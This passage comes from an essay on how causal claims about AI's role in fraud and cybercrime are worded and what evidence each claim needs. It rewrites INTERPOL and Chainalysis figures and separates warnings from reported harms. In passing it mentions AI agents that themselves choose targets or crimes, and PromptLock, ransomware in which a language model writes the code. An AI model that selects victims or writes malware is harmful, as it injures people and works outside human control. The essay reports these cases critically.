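The user's rating also depended on how the story described the other participants. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had failed to test the AI for safety, the user's rating fell but the AI's hardly changed. In another version, they described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The rating of a user who had only asked for money fell to 25.0, about half its value when the AI was a single system, although the user had done the same thing.

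Most known frauds that involve AI resemble the top row of the table, because a person decided to steal and to use a cloned voice or a chatbot. Participants who knew that a person had made such decisions held that person mainly responsible. Carro and Lagnado used fictional stories and did not test headlines, but their results suggest that leaving the criminal out of a headline would make readers see AI as more of a cause.

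Writers can usually fix this by making the criminals the subject, as in "Fraudsters used a cloned voice to steal USD 40,000". This doesn't understate AI's contribution, since the voice may still have been necessary to the fraud. It could leave out others who played a part, such as a bank that let the payment through, so a longer article should mention them. When an AI agent itself picks the target or the crime, as some have begun to do, AI should be the subject.

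### Phrases and the evidence they need

The table lists some common phrases, from claims about one fraud to claims about a country's total. The last column gives the minimum evidence needed to support each phrase.

| Phrase | What it claims | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| "AI was used in this fraud" | AI was present | A recording, chat log or file that an examiner can check |
| "AI was used in 20 per cent of frauds" | AI was present in that share of cases | A random sample of cases, which investigators examine for AI in the same way |
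| "AI contributed to this fraud" | AI carried out a step that led to the loss | A dated sequence of events in which the victim acted on what the AI produced |
| "AI was needed for this fraud" | The loss would not have happened without AI | The same sequence, and good reason to think the offender's other methods would have failed |
| "AI makes this fraud more effective" | AI works better than a named alternative | An experiment that compares AI with the tool offenders would otherwise use |
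| "AI increased fraud" | There was more fraud than there would have been without AI | An estimate of fraud without AI, with a plausible range entirely below the actual number |
| "AI drove most of the rise" | AI explains more than half of an increase | The same kind of estimate, with AI's share above half across the plausible range, and no change in recording that could explain the rise |
| "AI made no difference to fraud" | The total would have been about the same | An estimate precise enough to rule out any effect that would matter |

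The invented country whose frauds rose from 1,000 to 1,200 shows how to choose between the last three. Suppose an analyst estimates that there would have been 1,100 frauds without AI, with a plausible range of 1,050 to 1,150. AI then added between 50 and 150 frauds, or 25 to 75 per cent of the rise. The analyst can write that AI increased fraud, but not that it drove most of the rise, because its share may be above or below half. If the plausible range were 980 to 1,220, AI could have added 220 frauds or prevented 20, and the analyst should say that the effect is unknown. A range of 1,190 to 1,210 would justify saying that AI made little difference.

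People who say there is "no evidence" that AI increased fraud often mean to suggest that it didn't. Supporting that claim requires the evidence in the bottom row, which a country doesn't have if it has never estimated how much fraud it would have had without AI.

"Contributed to" is the easiest of these phrases to misuse. An investigator can show that AI contributed to one fraud by examining that fraud. "AI contributed to the rise in fraud" needs the same evidence as "AI increased fraud", though it sounds more modest, because it means that the rise would have been smaller without AI. Adding "may have" tells readers little, since AI may have contributed to almost anything. It is more useful to say what makes the effect likely and what nobody has measured yet.

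### Three claims rewritten

A good causal claim gives the comparison, the outcome, the size of the difference and the uncertainty. If one of these is missing from the evidence, the sentence should make that clear. A version of INTERPOL's 55 per cent claim that fits the survey would be:

Officials in about 20 of 36 African countries told INTERPOL that they saw AI in cybercrime occasionally or frequently in 2025. INTERPOL did not measure what share of crimes involved AI or how many would have happened without it, and it published no figure for earlier years.

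This is longer, but a headline need not be much longer. "Police in 20 of 36 African countries at least occasionally see AI in cybercrime" has one more word than INTERPOL's own headline.

The second claim concerns sextortion, in which criminals threaten to release intimate images unless the victim pays. INTERPOL's full assessment says that sextortion surged in 2025, "likely because of AI's ability to generate highly realistic synthetic media". The same paragraph reports 600,000 detections by TrendAI, a security company, and explains that most were bulk emails sent by Phorpiex, a network of hijacked computers. Criminals can send such threats without having an image, real or fake, of any recipient. JURIST then described the detections as "cases" and added that offenders frequently used AI-generated media.

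AI probably does matter for some victims. INTERPOL also reports that criminals can now make realistic explicit images from a single photograph, and that losses among young victims in Ghana rose fivefold, largely because of deepfakes. The source it cites for Ghana is an article in the opinion section of a newspaper's website. A fairer summary would be:

Officials told INTERPOL that sextortion surged in Africa in 2025. TrendAI detected about 600,000 attempts, but most were bulk emails from one botnet, and such emails do not depend on AI. Criminals also use AI to fake intimate images of victims. INTERPOL does not say how many people this affected, so AI's share of the surge is unknown.

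The third is the claim that AI-enabled scams are 4.5 times more profitable, which comes from Chainalysis's comparison of two groups of cryptocurrency scammers. Here the comparison, the outcome and the size are all available, and the headline writers left out the uncertainty and mistook revenue for profit:

Scam operations that Chainalysis saw paying AI vendors took in USD 3.2 million on average, compared with USD 719,000 for other operations. The AI buyers were probably already larger gangs, so the gap does not show how much AI added to their income.

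None of these versions says that AI is unimportant. They would also be easy to update when better evidence arrives.

### Warnings before the evidence is in

Police officers and safety researchers might object that such strict wording would keep them quiet until it was too late. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by a large international group of experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may adopt measures that prove useless or harmful, while those that wait for better evidence may leave people unprotected. It also notes that criminals' use of AI is well documented, but that there is little systematic data on how common or severe the resulting harm is. If nobody collects that data, requiring a comparison group for every statement about AI fraud could silence people for years while victims lose money.

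This is a good argument for acting early. *Consistency of causal claims in observational studies*, which reviews papers from a general medical journal, recommends weighing the cost of a false alarm against the cost of missing a real effect. Suppose call-backs would cost a bank USD 1 million and prevent USD 20 million of losses if cloned-voice fraud became common, but nothing otherwise. The bank should introduce them if it thinks the chance of such fraud becoming common is above 5 per cent, even if it cannot show that AI has already increased fraud.

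The bank can warn its customers without claiming that AI caused a rise in fraud. It could tell them: "Fraudsters can now imitate the voices of people you know. We don't know how many of them do it. If someone phones to ask for money, call them back on a number you already have." This warning doesn't depend on last year's losses, so the bank could send it as soon as the software exists, well before anyone can estimate AI's effect.

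A forecast should let readers tell what has happened from what the writer expects to happen. INTERPOL's assessment twice discusses PromptLock, a piece of ransomware that uses a language model to write its own code. A chapter on how criminals use AI calls it an "emerging strain". Three pages later, INTERPOL explains that PromptLock is a concept from academic research, that it proves the technology exists, and that criminals will sooner or later use something similar. The later passage is a proper warning because it makes that distinction. It would be more useful with a date and a probability, such as a 70 per cent chance that police will confirm a criminal attack of this kind by the end of 2027. Anyone could then check the forecast against what happened, which is much harder to do with a statement that AI is "driving" crime.

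Companies already separate warnings from reported harms in their annual reports. For *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) used a language model to classify 9,821 reports from companies listed in Britain. The share that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8 per cent in 2020 to 41.2 per cent in 2025. In the whole collection, only seven reports disclosed a specific past harm that AI had caused. Such harms may be more common than this count suggests, since a company may not recognise them or may prefer not to tell its shareholders.

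The warnings were mostly vague. Jaworski and Sutton classed the AI risk disclosures in only 4.3 per cent of the 2025 reports as substantive, meaning that they described a specific way AI could cause harm and what the company was doing about it. If a board writes only that AI "may impact our business", shareholders learn nothing, because the warning is too vague to turn out wrong.

A careful warning will probably attract less attention than a claim that AI drives 55 per cent of cybercrime, and police forces compete for attention and money. But exaggeration also does harm. Once journalists found out what NCMEC's 485,000 AI-related reports consisted of, it became easier to dismiss the whole problem, including the real cases of people using AI tools on abuse images. Child-protection workers who need money to deal with those cases now also have to explain what was wrong with the earlier number.
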